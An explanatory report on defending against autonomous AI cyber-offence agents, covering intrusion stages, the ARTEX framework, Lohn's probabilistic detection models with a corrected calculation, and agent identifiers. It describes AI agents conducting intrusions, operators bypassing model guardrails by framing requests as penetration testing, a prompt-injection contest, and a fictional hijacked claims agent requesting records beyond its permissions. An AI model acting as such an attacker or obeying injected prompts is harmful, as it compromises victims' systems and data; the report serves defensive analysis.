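# Detection-based defence against autonomous cyber-offence agents

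## What are offensive agents, and what does it mean to defend by detecting them?

An offensive agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps of a cyber intrusion with little or no human direction. Criminals and state-backed spies began using them in live attacks in 2025, and by autumn 2026 free software had made them available to people with little technical skill.

Detection-based defence is one way to counter these attackers, and it assumes that some of a network's protections will fail. The defender relies on noticing the intruder's repeated attempts, removing the intruder and repairing what it broke, all before it reaches its target. How well this can work depends on the steps an intruder has to take and the traces each one leaves.

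### The stages of an intrusion

Suppose an attacker wants the customer records of a 300-person company that makes industrial pumps. The company has a public website, a remote login for staff, an old portal for suppliers, a database that holds the customer records, and a directory server, which stores every staff account and controls who can open what.

The attacker begins with reconnaissance, finding out which of the company's systems face the internet and which look weak. A person in a hurry would try only the website and the staff login, but an agent can examine everything, including the supplier portal that nobody has looked at for six years. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an alert about the best known of the new attack tools, says that ARTEX is good at finding neglected systems of this kind. Agents also search outside the company's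 own machines. Microsoft has seen them search public code for passwords and keys that developers left there by mistake, and one agent went from that search to stealing data in five minutes, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

First entry is when the attacker gains a working presence inside the target's systems. At the pump company, that might mean logging in to the supplier portal with a weak administrator password. The FBI lists entry routes that are mostly familiar to security teams: leaked credentials, flaws in web applications, and trusted connections from a partner's network.

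The portal account cannot open the customer database, so the attacker now has to gain privileges by taking over an account with more rights or exploiting a flaw that grants them. Agents do this by trying many actions quickly. @IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX ログで分かる攻撃の特徴と痕跡*, a Japanese account of findings by Google and the FBI, describes an agent that ran 27 operations in 23 seconds to learn what a stolen cloud account could do, a pace that distinguishes its logs from a person's.

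The agent then moves between machines, from the portal to the directory server and on to the database. Agents tend to take an inventory first, and one listed more than 110,000 entries in a victim's directory. Agents also fail at this stage, and the FBI records cases in which protective software on the machines blocked their attempts to reach directory servers.

In the last stage, the attacker steals data or does damage by copying the records, encrypting them for ransom, or shutting something down. South Korean financial institutions lost the personal information of about 67,000 people to attackers who used ARTEX. The whole sequence can be short. The FBI says some intrusions go from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign that @IT describes, the attackers usually took about four hours to get from the first compromised account to deep access, and once took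 15 minutes.

Attackers already use AI at every stage of an intrusion. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed 832 accounts and found that together they had used AI for all 14 tactics in a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour. This does not mean that any single account automated an intrusion from beginning to end.

A barrier is any control an intruder must get past, such as a login, a permission or a network boundary. An attempt is one try at getting past one barrier. A campaign is every attempt one attacker makes against one target until the attacker succeeds or is removed by the defender. The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that the defender recognises a given attempt as hostile.

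Attempts and successes are easy to confuse, even in official documents. The FBI wrote that a compromised backup service had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer environments. Help Net Security, reporting Microsoft's findings on the same case, describes *attempted sign-ins* to that many environments.

### How an agent differs from a script, a worm and a person

A script runs a fixed list of commands, so it fails if the pump company has moved its login page, whereas an agent reads the error and tries something else. In *ARTEX explained*, Shivam contrasts conventional security testing tools, which follow predefined scans, with ARTEX, which selects its next step based on the results of earlier ones.

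A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms can spread fast (the Morris worm of 1988 infected thousands of computers within a day), but every copy behaves alike. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), point out that this helps defenders, because one patch or one shared description of the worm can stop all the copies at once. Defenders lose that advantage against agents that adapt to each target.

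Human operators adapt too, and the good ones do it better than current agents, but they are scarce. That scarcity is central to the argument that Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, makes in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*. Skilled attackers used to spend their time on valuable targets, and other targets got only automated scanning. Agents run on cheap computing power, so attackers can now give a pump company the kind of scrutiny they once gave banks.

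The evidence so far supports Roth more on how many organisations agents can attack than on how far they can get inside each one. CrowdStrike, another security firm, found that a group linked to China had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, but confirmed activity after the initial break-in at only nine. A human operator also steered the agents at key decision points.

"Little or no human direction" therefore covers a range. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a 2025 campaign in which AI agents did 80–90% of the work for GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group. They also cite simulated intrusions that two 2026 models completed unaided against small, weakly defended networks. Google has since found a server running a framework that compared web applications before and after a security patch, worked out the flaw, wrote an attack and launched it. Google said this was the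 first time it had seen attackers automate that work with no human in the loop, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). The framework automated one part of an intrusion. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reported that Google still considered sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks three to six months away.

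### Agentic offensive frameworks

Most attackers use an existing agentic offensive framework rather than build an offensive agent from scratch. Such a framework is software that coordinates one or more AI models and hacking tools to attack a target the operator names. In July 2026, a GitHub user called Autumn-27 published one such framework, ARTEX, for authorised penetration testing, in which a company permits someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Criminals were using it within weeks. The developer withdrew the code in October, but copies and modified versions were already circulating. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) counted 2,557 systems that had hosted the software, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. Some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

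Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* relays Microsoft's account of how ARTEX divides the work. The operator sets the attack's target and aim, such as obtaining the pump company's customer records. A goals model breaks this into objectives that the software can verify, such as having a working login. Planner agents propose steps, worker agents carry them out with existing hacking tools, and the planners use the results to propose the next steps. A reporter agent writes up each stage for the operator, with instructions for reproducing it.

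Google describes PentAGI, CAIRN and CyberStrikeAI as systems that coordinate specialised agents and adjust their tactics based on results, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*.

Dividing the work this way causes problems. In one intrusion that @IT describes, a single operation produced 240 log events, including errors which suggested that several sub-agents had pursued the same objective and overwritten each other's work. ARTEX responded by rebuilding its scripts and changing how it ran them. This persistence helps an attacker, but it also leaves a lot of evidence in the logs.

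ARTEX relies on an outside AI model, which the operator connects to it. The FBI found that attackers mostly pick inexpensive models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which showed no observable guardrails when users presented the work as penetration testing. A refusal by one AI company therefore does little to stop a determined operator, who can switch to another company's model.

On 30 November 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, issued an alert about these tools. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" in the United States. The victims included federal civilian agencies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA did not say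 how many incidents there were or name any of the federal agencies, as MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* noted.

CISA was more definite about what had changed. In its view, the frameworks have not changed attackers' methods or the weaknesses they exploit, but they let attackers break in faster, target more organisations and try a wider variety of routes. If that is right, much of what defenders already know how to look for still applies, but they have less time to find it and more places to search.

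### Preventing, detecting, responding and evicting

Prevention means that a barrier stops an attempted attack. Detection means that the defender notices the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Response is everything the defender does next, such as investigating, disconnecting a server or preserving evidence. Eviction is the part of response that removes a detected attacker from the system and closes the access it used. If the pump company wipes its portal server but leaves the stolen administrator password valid, the attacker can log in again.

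US policy now treats prevention alone as insufficient. In CISA's October 2026 strategy, acting director Nick Anderson wrote that a strong defence cannot guarantee an end to intrusions, and that defenders must be ready to detect adversaries quickly and "evict them decisively" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA 2030 Sets Out ‘Aggressive, Anticipatory’ Cyber Defense Strategy*).

Organisations differ widely on this, as CISA staff showed when they simulated attacks on two critical infrastructure operators that had asked for a test.

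*CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes the results at two operators. At one, the testers broke into several workstations, raised their privileges and moved to other systems. The security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's alerts and responds to them, never flagged the activity. At the other, the centre caught and isolated the first intrusion attempt. The testers had to continue as if they had already broken in, and the centre intercepted part of that work too.

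Signature detection, one of several ways to notice intruders, compares activity with a list of known patterns from past attacks. These patterns, called signatures, include network addresses and file hashes (short codes computed from a file's contents). The method works well against repeated attacks but poorly against new ones. Microsoft found that ARTEX users can get past simple versions of it by varying their network addresses and other identifiers.

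Behavioural detection flags activity that departs from what is normal on a system. If the pump company's supplier portal has never queried the directory server, a thousand queries in a minute stand out, even when the intruder holds a valid password. But unusual activity is often innocent, so the method also produces false alarms.

A decoy is a fake system, file or credential with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect. Fake systems are called honeypots, and fake files or credentials are called honeytokens. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends honeytokens both to give early warning and to use up an agent's time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

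### The case for putting detection first

Mittelsteadt and colleagues at IAPS group defences against offensive agents under four aims. Delay means slowing the spread of dangerous cyber capabilities. Defend means hardening targets and reducing what attackers can reach. Detect means identifying the activity of offensive agents, and disrupt means making it harder for those agents to operate or neutralising them. They want progress on all four aims, but argue that governments and companies should prioritise detection.

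Their main reason is that other defences depend on detection. The pump company cannot evict an agent it has not noticed, and nobody can take down an attacker's servers without first identifying them. Detection also supplies evidence for policy. Mittelsteadt and colleagues complain that policymakers have no empirical basis for judging the threat, and CISA still reports "numerous incidents" without giving a count, which suggests that the problem remains. They also cite research indicating that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. The intuition is that when an intruder needs many attempts, the defender has a chance to notice each one.

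They expect agents to vary their behaviour so much that signatures go out of date quickly, to spread the steps of an attack over several AI models and vendors, and to strike many sectors at once. The frameworks of late 2026 fit the expectation about many sectors better than the one about varied behaviour. Google found that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave recognisable traces, though it expects them to become stealthier.

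Roth objects that although an alert can arrive within seconds, the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He would rather reduce what attackers can reach by requiring a justification for every service, plugin and long-lived password. CISA's advice also starts with reducing exposure, then covers detection and response.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Roth and CISA advise organisations on defending their own networks, whereas IAPS mostly recommends where research and public money should go, on the grounds that almost nothing is known about how offensive agents behave. But Roth's point still qualifies the IAPS argument, since detecting an intruder helps little if the defender cannot act before the theft.

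### Access, network and ecosystem

No single sensor will catch every agent, so Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose detection-in-depth, which means overlapping detection at several levels. IAPS's *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents* describes the mechanisms they recommend.

The access level is the point where an agent tries to enter a system. At the pump company, this is the login page of the supplier portal, where defenders need to know who or what is trying to log in. IAPS proposes agent identifiers, which are lasting, verifiable credentials that identify which AI agent is acting and for whom. An attacker has no reason to carry an honest one, so identifiers are useful in large part because they make legitimate agents easier to tell apart from the rest.

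At the network level, which IAPS calls the activity level, the agent is already inside and the defender watches what it does. Defences at this level include behavioural detection, decoys and triage, which is the sorting of alerts into those to investigate and those to dismiss. IAPS wants AI systems to take over triage, partly because it expects the number of alerts to grow.

The ecosystem level covers activity that no single organisation can fully see. The pump company may notice one odd login. The provider of the attacker's AI model may have a record of requests that look like ordinary security testing, and a cloud company may be renting out the server that connects to the portal and to 200 other firms in the same week. IAPS proposes a common format for reporting such activity and an international exchange where model providers, cloud companies and others could combine their evidence.

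## How can detecting repeated attempts stop an attacker that no single barrier stops?

Many small chances to notice an intruder can add up to a large one. Mittelsteadt and colleagues base their case for detection on a mathematical model of this effect by Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He published it in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) and revised it in May 2026. The equations and main example are the same in Lohn (2026).

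Lohn's model combines two strategies from his earlier *Defense in Depth* (2019) and applies them to attackers that learn from their failures. In a blockade, the defender hopes that at least one barrier will hold. In a delay strategy, the defender expects every barrier to fall and uses the delay to find the intruder. Lohn offers the result as a starting point for intuition, and the numbers in his examples are illustrative.

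### Blockade

Suppose the pump company has three barriers between the internet and its customer database, and each one fails half the time. An attacker that gets one try at each barrier passes all three with probability ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. If ten such attackers each try something different, the chance that at least one gets through is 74%.

The general formula covers *n* barriers, each of which fails with probability *p*, and *N* campaigns, each of which gets one try at every barrier. The probability *L* of at least one breach is:

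L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Here p^n is the chance that one campaign passes every barrier, so 1 − p^n is the chance that it fails somewhere. The chance that all *N* campaigns fail is (1 − p^n)^N, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p^n)^N.

The 74% risk holds only if the ten attackers are independent, meaning that one attacker's failure doesn't change the next one's chance of success. Ten copies of a worm are not independent, because they all behave alike. If the company's barriers stop the first copy, they stop the other nine too, so the risk stays at one in eight however many copies there are. Lohn says the same of botnets (networks of hijacked machines that obey one operator), but thinks AI could make attacks independent.

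More attackers therefore means more risk, but extra barriers reduce the risk quickly. If the pump company doubles its three barriers to six, the chance of a breach by ten independent attackers drops from 74% to about 15%. In one of Lohn's examples, ten barriers that each fail 43% of the time keep the breach risk from five attackers at one in a thousand. By the same formula, 27 such barriers, nearly three times as many, would hold that risk against five million attackers, a million times as many. The defender could instead keep the ten barriers and harden them until each fails only about 11% of the time, roughly a quarter as often as before.

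Lohn gives every barrier the same *p*, a cautious simplification because unequal barriers with the same average failure rate let fewer attackers through. Two barriers that each fail half the time let through a quarter of attackers, while a perfect barrier and a useless one together let through none.

Real agents seem to fall somewhere between a worm and a crowd of independent attackers. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four AI models 100 times against an identical, deliberately weak server with three services to break into. A worm would have produced the same result every time. The models broke into all three services in between 25 and 85 of their 100 runs, depending on the model, and GPT-4o-mini went through the stages of the attack in 98 different sequences. These were small or older models, and overload at Anthropic's service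 cut short 39 of the runs with Claude Sonnet 4, so we can learn little about today's agents from the success rates and more from the variation between runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) found similar variation on a set of 79 cyber tasks, where one model solved 45 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and a second model did the same on 39.

Newer models have been more consistent on a different kind of work. *CWE-bench* (2026) tests whether agents can repair security flaws, and gave each agent four tries at 250 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded all four times on 138 tasks, had mixed results on 44 and failed every time on the other 68, so it succeeded on at least about 60% of its tries. If each try had independently had that chance of success, Astra would have solved at least 97% of the tasks at least once. It solved only 73%, because some tasks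 were beyond it and trying again didn't help.

If breaking in works like repairing, which is not a safe assumption, a barrier that defeats an agent once is more likely to defeat it again, which helps the defender. An attacker can regain some variety between attempts by switching models. In the same test, Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder and Gemini 4 Argon each solved between 193 and 198 tasks, but together they solved 226.

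### Delay

A delay strategy depends on how fast the attacker gets past barriers and how fast the defender discovers an attacker at work. Lohn describes the first by τ, the time needed for each barrier, and the second by λ, the rate of discovery. If the pump company takes four hours on average to discover an intruder, λ is one quarter per hour.

He assumes that λ stays constant. An intruder who has spent three hours on a barrier is then no easier or harder to find in the next minute than one who has just arrived. He also assumes that intruders cover their tracks, so the defender can catch them only at the barrier they are working on. Under these assumptions, the chance of getting past one barrier undiscovered is e^(−λτ), where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of getting past all *n* barriers undiscovered is:

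e^(−λτn)

If an attacker needs an hour for each barrier at the pump company, λτ is one quarter. With four barriers, the attacker has a 37% chance of reaching the database unnoticed. An agent that needs only 15 minutes for each barrier has a 78% chance. If the company then cuts its average detection time from four hours to one, the agent's chance falls back to 37%.

The important quantity is λτ, the time the attacker needs to get through a barrier divided by the average time the defender needs to discover the attacker. Lohn calls this the defensive speed advantage. When λτ is 1, about 21 barriers keep the risk from a million campaigns at one in a thousand. If attackers double their speed and the defender doesn't, λτ falls to one half and the defender needs 42 barriers to keep the risk the same.

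The defender does much better when detection speeds up as much as the attackers do. The ratio then stays the same, and the only change is that attackers can fit more campaigns into a month. Starting from a ratio of 1, a millionfold speed-up on both sides requires only about 14 extra barriers.

It is unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more speed from AI. Lohn points out that many attack steps were already fast or can't go much faster. Software has scanned networks automatically for years, connection speed limits how fast files can be stolen, and phishing has to wait for a person to click. Attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can also slow attacks by locking accounts after failed logins, limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

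The intrusions of 2026 suggest that this list omits an important source of speed. An agent that runs 27 operations in 23 seconds saves the time a person spends reading each result and deciding what to do next; its network is no faster. Defenders who still rely on people to read results and make decisions will see λτ fall.

### Attackers that learn

In the blockade model, each campaign gets one try at each barrier, but an agent can keep trying. It can use a second password or a different flaw, and once it gets through, it can keep that access while it works on the next barrier. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of an op-ed by Lohn, describes the danger as layered defence breaking down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale.

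Lohn first considers an extreme case in which each barrier holds once, and the attacker learns from that failure exactly how to beat it. The attacker then needs two attempts per barrier, so it can pass 15 barriers in only 30 attempts.

Harder barriers take more attempts. From here on, *p* is the chance that a single attempt breaks a barrier. The average number of failures before the first success is (1 − p)/p. If *p* is 5%, the attacker fails 19 times on average and succeeds on the 20th try. Since a broken barrier stays broken for that attacker, the failures simply add up across *n* barriers:

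average number of failed attempts = n(1 − p)/p

With 15 barriers, this comes to 285 failures plus 15 successes. If an attacker couldn't keep its progress, it would have to break all 15 barriers in one pass, with a chance of about one in 33 billion billion. Keeping its progress lets it complete this practically impossible attack in about 300 attempts. Barriers alone can't stop such an attacker, because it will eventually get through if it keeps trying.

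What can stop it is detection. The defender notices each failed attempt with probability *d*, so each one escapes notice with probability u = 1 − d. For a campaign to go unnoticed, every failed attempt has to escape, and Lohn gives the probability as:

u^(n(1 − p)/p)

His main example has 15 barriers, and *p* and *d* are both 5%. The defender therefore misses 95% of failed attempts. But the attacker makes 285 of them, so the chance that the defender misses every one is 0.95^285, or about one in 2.2 million.

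Lohn then supposes that the defender faces 100,000 campaigns. These could come from 100,000 attackers or from 1,000 attackers who each come back 99 times after the defender removes them. The chance that at least one campaign succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − 0.00000045)^100,000 ≈ 4.4%

In the model, a defender who detects only 1 in 20 failed attempts keeps the risk from 100,000 campaigns below 5%, even though every barrier eventually breaks. This result explains why the model appeals to people who want governments to invest in detection.

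Lohn also gives a rule of thumb for when such a defence is viable, where *N* is the number of campaigns and ln is the natural logarithm:

nd/p − ln(N) > 1

In practice Lohn wants the left side to exceed 1 by "more than a few". In his example the left side is 15 − 11.5, or 3.5. The defender controls the number of barriers *n*, the detection rate *d* and the number of attempts each barrier takes, 1/p. Doubling any one of them doubles nd/p, which Lohn calculates would cut the breach risk in his example from about 5% to about one in 100 million.

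### Lucky attackers

The formula is flawed because it uses the average number of failed attempts for every campaign. Some attackers will be lucky and fail fewer times, and they are the ones who get through.

Suppose that half of all attackers break a single barrier without failing, and the other half fail 38 times first. The average is 19 failures, as in Lohn's example, and putting 19 into the formula gives a 38% chance of getting past unnoticed. But the first half are certain to go unnoticed and the other half have a 14% chance, so the true figure is 57%. The formula's figure is too low because the first 19 failures reduce the chance of going unnoticed by more than the next 19 do.

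This is Jensen's inequality. Lohn uses it to show that giving all barriers the same *p* is cautious, because it understates the defender's advantage. For instance, an attacker fails 98 times on average in getting past two barriers with a *p* of 2%, but 131 times if one barrier has a *p* of 1% and the other 3%. Averaging over the attacker's luck, however, overstates the defender's advantage.

The following correction is this report's own calculation, not Lohn's. It keeps his assumptions and numbers but lets the number of attempts vary at random, as it would if each attempt had the same 5% chance of working.

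Each attempt at a barrier can end in one of three ways:

- The attempt breaks the barrier, with probability p = 0.05.
- The attempt fails and the defender notices, with probability d(1 − p) = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
- The attempt fails and nobody notices, with probability 0.9025. The attacker then tries again from the same position.

The third outcome changes nothing, so the contest at each barrier comes down to which of the other two happens first. The attacker's chance *s* of breaking the barrier before the defender notices is:

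s = p / (p + d(1 − p)) = 0.05 / 0.0975 ≈ 0.513

Each barrier is therefore close to a coin toss. The attacker has to win 15 in a row:

s^15 = 0.513^15 ≈ 0.0000446, or about one in 22,400

This is 100 times the chance that Lohn's formula gives. Over 100,000 campaigns, the defender should expect about 4.5 successful breaches, and the chance of at least one is:

L = 1 − (1 − 0.0000446)^100,000 ≈ 98.8%

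So the risk in the same example is about 99%, where Lohn has less than 5%.

The difference comes from a small minority of campaigns that fail unusually few times. The average campaign fails 285 times and has a one in 2.2 million chance of escaping notice. A typical successful campaign fails about 139 times, half as often, which gives it a one in 1,250 chance. Only about 1% of campaigns would fail so few times, but that is still about 1,000 out of 100,000.

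If the defender notices every failed attempt, *d* is 1 and Lohn's formula puts the risk at zero, even though an attacker could still break every barrier on the first try. The corrected formula gives the probability of that, p^n, which matches the blockade model.

Lohn's formula counts only failed attempts as chances to notice the attacker. If the defender can also notice successful attempts, at the same 5% rate, the corrected risk falls from 99% to about 87%.

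Lohn's figure holds if every campaign needs about the average number of attempts, which could happen if breaking a barrier takes a fixed amount of work. Some evidence points this way, since all four models Erdem tested tended to make their first successful break-in after four to six steps. But Erdem had deliberately given the target well-known flaws, and the opening steps were mostly routine scanning.

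The number of attempts attackers need to get past a defence seems to vary a great deal. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest in which teams tried to slip malicious instructions past three kinds of detector. Successful teams needed an average of 89 submissions to beat the weakest detector, with a spread of 426, and 506 to beat the strongest, with a spread of 948. If luck were the only source of variation, the spread would be about as large as the average. Here it was roughly two to five times as large, partly because some teams were better than others and some levels were harder.

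This kind of attack differs from a network intrusion, and the attackers were teams in a contest, but the result suggests that the corrected calculation may underestimate the number of breaches because it assumes every attacker is equally skilled. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 campaigns came from better attackers who break a barrier on one attempt in five. Each would have a 6% chance of passing all 15 barriers unnoticed, so those 100 campaigns alone would produce about six breaches.

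### More barriers or better detection

The case for detection still holds under the corrected model, but the correction changes how much defence is enough and how much each improvement helps the defender. The table compares the two formulas for 100,000 campaigns.

| Defence | Risk by Lohn's formula | Risk if attempts vary at random |
|---|---|---|
| 15 barriers, *p* and *d* both 5% | 4.4% | 98.8% |
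| 22 barriers | 0.005% | 4.1% |
| 15 barriers, detection rate doubled to 10% | about 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| 15 barriers, each taking twice as many attempts | about 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| 30 barriers | about 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

Lohn's main conclusion still holds: defenders can offset a multiplying number of attackers by adding barriers one by one. Each extra barrier roughly halves a campaign's chance of success. To keep the risk that any campaign succeeds below 5%, the defender needs 15 barriers against 1,000 campaigns, 22 against 100,000 and 29 against 10 million, so each hundredfold increase in campaigns requires about seven more barriers.

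The three kinds of improvement are no longer interchangeable. Doubling the number of barriers is now worth far more than doubling the detection rate, because the attacker must get past twice as many barriers before being detected, whereas better detection only lowers its chance of getting past each one. Better detection is also limited, since *d* can't go above 1. Detection and hardness remain roughly interchangeable, because both affect whether the attacker gets past a barrier before being noticed. The two formulas give similar results only when an attempt is much less likely to be noticed than to succeed. A single barrier then gives little protection, and the defender needs a great many of them.

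A company should not always prefer more barriers. Doubling them from 15 to 30 is a big project, and as Lohn notes, every barrier can add expense, slow down work and annoy users. A company with 15 barriers could bring the risk below 5% by adding seven more, or by raising its detection rate from 5% to about 8.6%. Improving detection may well be cheaper. So Mittelsteadt and colleagues are still right that a modest improvement in detection can make a large difference, though the improvement has to be somewhat larger than Lohn's formula implies.

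Many systems have far fewer than 15 barriers, and detecting repeated attempts helps a defender very little if the attacker needs only a few. Lohn lists passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, anomaly detection, intrusion detection and restricted permissions among the defences of a large organisation, but says that a web service open to the internet may have fewer, such as a web application firewall and a check on user input. If the pump company's supplier portal has just those two, with *p* and *d* at 5%, a single campaign has a 26% chance of getting past both unnoticed, and the chance that at least one of ten campaigns does so is 95%.

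### The remaining assumptions

Both versions of the calculation depend on several other assumptions.

Counting 15 barriers as 15 assumes that they are independent, so that breaking one doesn't help with the next. A stolen administrator password might open five of them at once. Lohn's 2019 paper allows for this with a dependence factor, which raises the chance that later barriers fail once the first has, but leaves it out of the model of attackers that learn. The paper also finds that similarity among attackers helps the defender more than similarity among barriers hurts. That was reassuring when many attackers used the same tools in the same way, but it is less so if agents vary what they do.

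The model assumes that every failed attempt has the same chance *d* of being noticed, from the first login to the last step before the database. A real network has parts that nobody watches, such as a forgotten supplier portal, and an agent may become harder to detect as it learns what sets off an alarm. If an attacker can find a route where *d* is close to zero, the barriers along it add almost no protection.

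The formula assumes that the attacker is gone as soon as a defender notices an attempt. In practice, somebody has to pick the alert out from the false alarms and then act on it. According to Florian Roth, a company can take an hour to decide whether to shut down a production system. An agent that kept up 27 operations every 23 seconds would carry out more than 4,000 in that time.

Lohn assumes that the defender's logs show which barriers the attacker broke, and that the defender then repairs them all by resetting passwords, correcting permissions and patching software, so the attacker has to start again at the first barrier. If the defender misses five of the 15 barriers, the next campaign faces only ten, and its chance of success rises from one in 22,400 to about one in 800.

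**Attackers don't share what they learn.** Each attacker has to break every barrier for itself. Lohn argues that attackers would be reluctant to share widely, because defenders might be listening and could fix whatever the attackers had broken. This may be less true of agents that work for the same operator, which can share results privately. An older version of Lohn's delay model didn't make this assumption. It added up the barriers broken by different attackers, so the number of barriers needed grew in direct proportion to the number of attackers. Lohn compared defending against many attackers in this way to "whack-a-mole" and judged it untenable.

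Lohn's model leaves out one benefit to the defender. When the pump company changes a stolen password or patches a flaw because of one attacker, it also shuts out every other attacker who had found the same way in. Where many attackers rely on the same weaknesses, the real risk would therefore be lower than the model suggests.

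## What can be detected at the point of access?

An attacker who uses an AI agent usually has to get through two points of access, one controlled by the target and the other by the AI model's provider. If the target is a pump company, for example, the first might be the login page of its supplier portal. The pump company can see what arrives at the portal, but not the instructions behind it. The provider can see those instructions and compare them with all the customer's other requests.

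### Agent identifiers

Websites mostly have to guess what is visiting them. A program that requests a web page also sends a line of text naming itself, but it can send any name. Amazon is suing the AI company Perplexity. According to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026), Amazon's core complaint is that Perplexity's Comet browser presents itself as ordinary Chrome and doesn't identify itself as an AI agent.

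Network addresses are weak evidence too. Many agents run on rented servers, and Meunier and Major (2026) point out in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that the address then belongs to the cloud company, with little to link it to the renter. The pump company also can't block every automated visitor. Programs now send 57.4% of web requests, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), and many of them are search engines, customers' assistants and other visitors that a business wants.

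An agent identifier would give honest agents a credential to present when they request access. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think any scheme meant to help with detection needs an identifier, a description of the agent, and a registry.

The identifier is a string of characters that belongs to one running copy of an agent, much as a driving licence number belongs to one driver. Websites already assign temporary identifiers, but these expire when the visit ends. An agent identifier stays the same across visits and organisations, so the pump company could look up everything a particular agent had done on its portal.

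A signed token contains both the identifier and the description, or metadata. The metadata can name the model the agent runs on, the company that built it, the tasks it may perform and the person who authorised it. If one agent launches others, the metadata can record that chain, so a defender can trace a helper agent back to a responsible human. To protect the token against forgery, the issuer signs it with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

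The registry issues, updates and revokes agents' identifiers. A valid signature shows only that the issuer once vouched for the agent. If somebody hijacks the agent a week later, its token will still have a valid signature, and the company checking it will learn of the problem only if it checks with the registry whether the identifier has been revoked.

### A hospital's claims agent

Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe a fictional hospital, Tokenridge General, that uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The hospital follows OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A), a proposed extension of a login protocol that many websites already use.

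The hospital first registers the agent with an identity provider, which issues a signed token carrying the identifier Agent85CTQ. According to the token, the agent is active, belongs to Tokenridge General, runs on a model called OpenModel-7B and may submit claims. The token also names Angela Smith, the staff member the agent acts for.

The agent then contacts an insurer, LLMutual, and presents its token. The insurer's server checks the signature, confirms with the registry that Agent85CTQ is genuine and active, and reads the list of actions the agent may take. The list includes submitting a claim, so the server lets the agent in and logs its actions under that identifier.

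While submitting the claim, the agent requests the patient's past insurance records. The token doesn't cover this request, so the insurer's security team notices the mismatch and blocks the agent. The team warns the health sector's information-sharing body about Agent85CTQ and calls the hospital. Hospital staff check their logs, find that the agent had read a malicious prompt that hijacked it, and shut it down.

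The insurer could have refused those requests without an identifier, by keeping old records out of reach of claims software. But the identifier makes the refusal more informative. An anonymous program that requests the wrong record may just be badly written. With the identifier, the insurer can tell that the program has departed from the purpose its owner declared in advance, and knows whom to call. In terms of Lohn's model, the identifier raises the detection rate and speeds up eviction.

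The example is favourable to detection, though, because the attacker hijacked an agent that already carried an honest identifier and then sent it outside its permitted tasks. If the attacker had used the agent to submit false claims, the token would have matched every request. Mittelsteadt and colleagues accept that an agent can do a lot of damage within its legitimate permissions, and that its logs may look routine until somebody reconstructs the whole sequence.

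A lasting identifier helps a little even then, because it lets the insurer learn what is normal for each agent. If Agent85CTQ has submitted about 40 claims every weekday for a year, 4,000 claims on a Sunday will stand out.

### Adoption by late 2026

Web Bot Auth is the furthest along of the schemes for the open web. The operator of an agent creates a pair of keys, publishes the public key at a fixed web address, and signs each request with the private key. Each request also includes that address, so the website can fetch the public key and check the signature. If the signature is valid, the site can allow, limit or block the sender by its web address, much as sites now do with network addresses.

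Meunier works at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. By September 2026 their text was a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind many of the internet's basic standards. It is still a draft, but Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI already use the protocol in production, according to *Verify an AI Agent*, a practitioners' guide last reviewed in August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google signs only some requests from some of its agents and advises websites to keep relying on network addresses and other older checks.

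Small companies may not have to check signatures themselves. Akamai, another company that carries traffic for websites, checks them for its customers and lets each customer decide whether to allow, challenge, delay or block a verified agent, according to Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic*.

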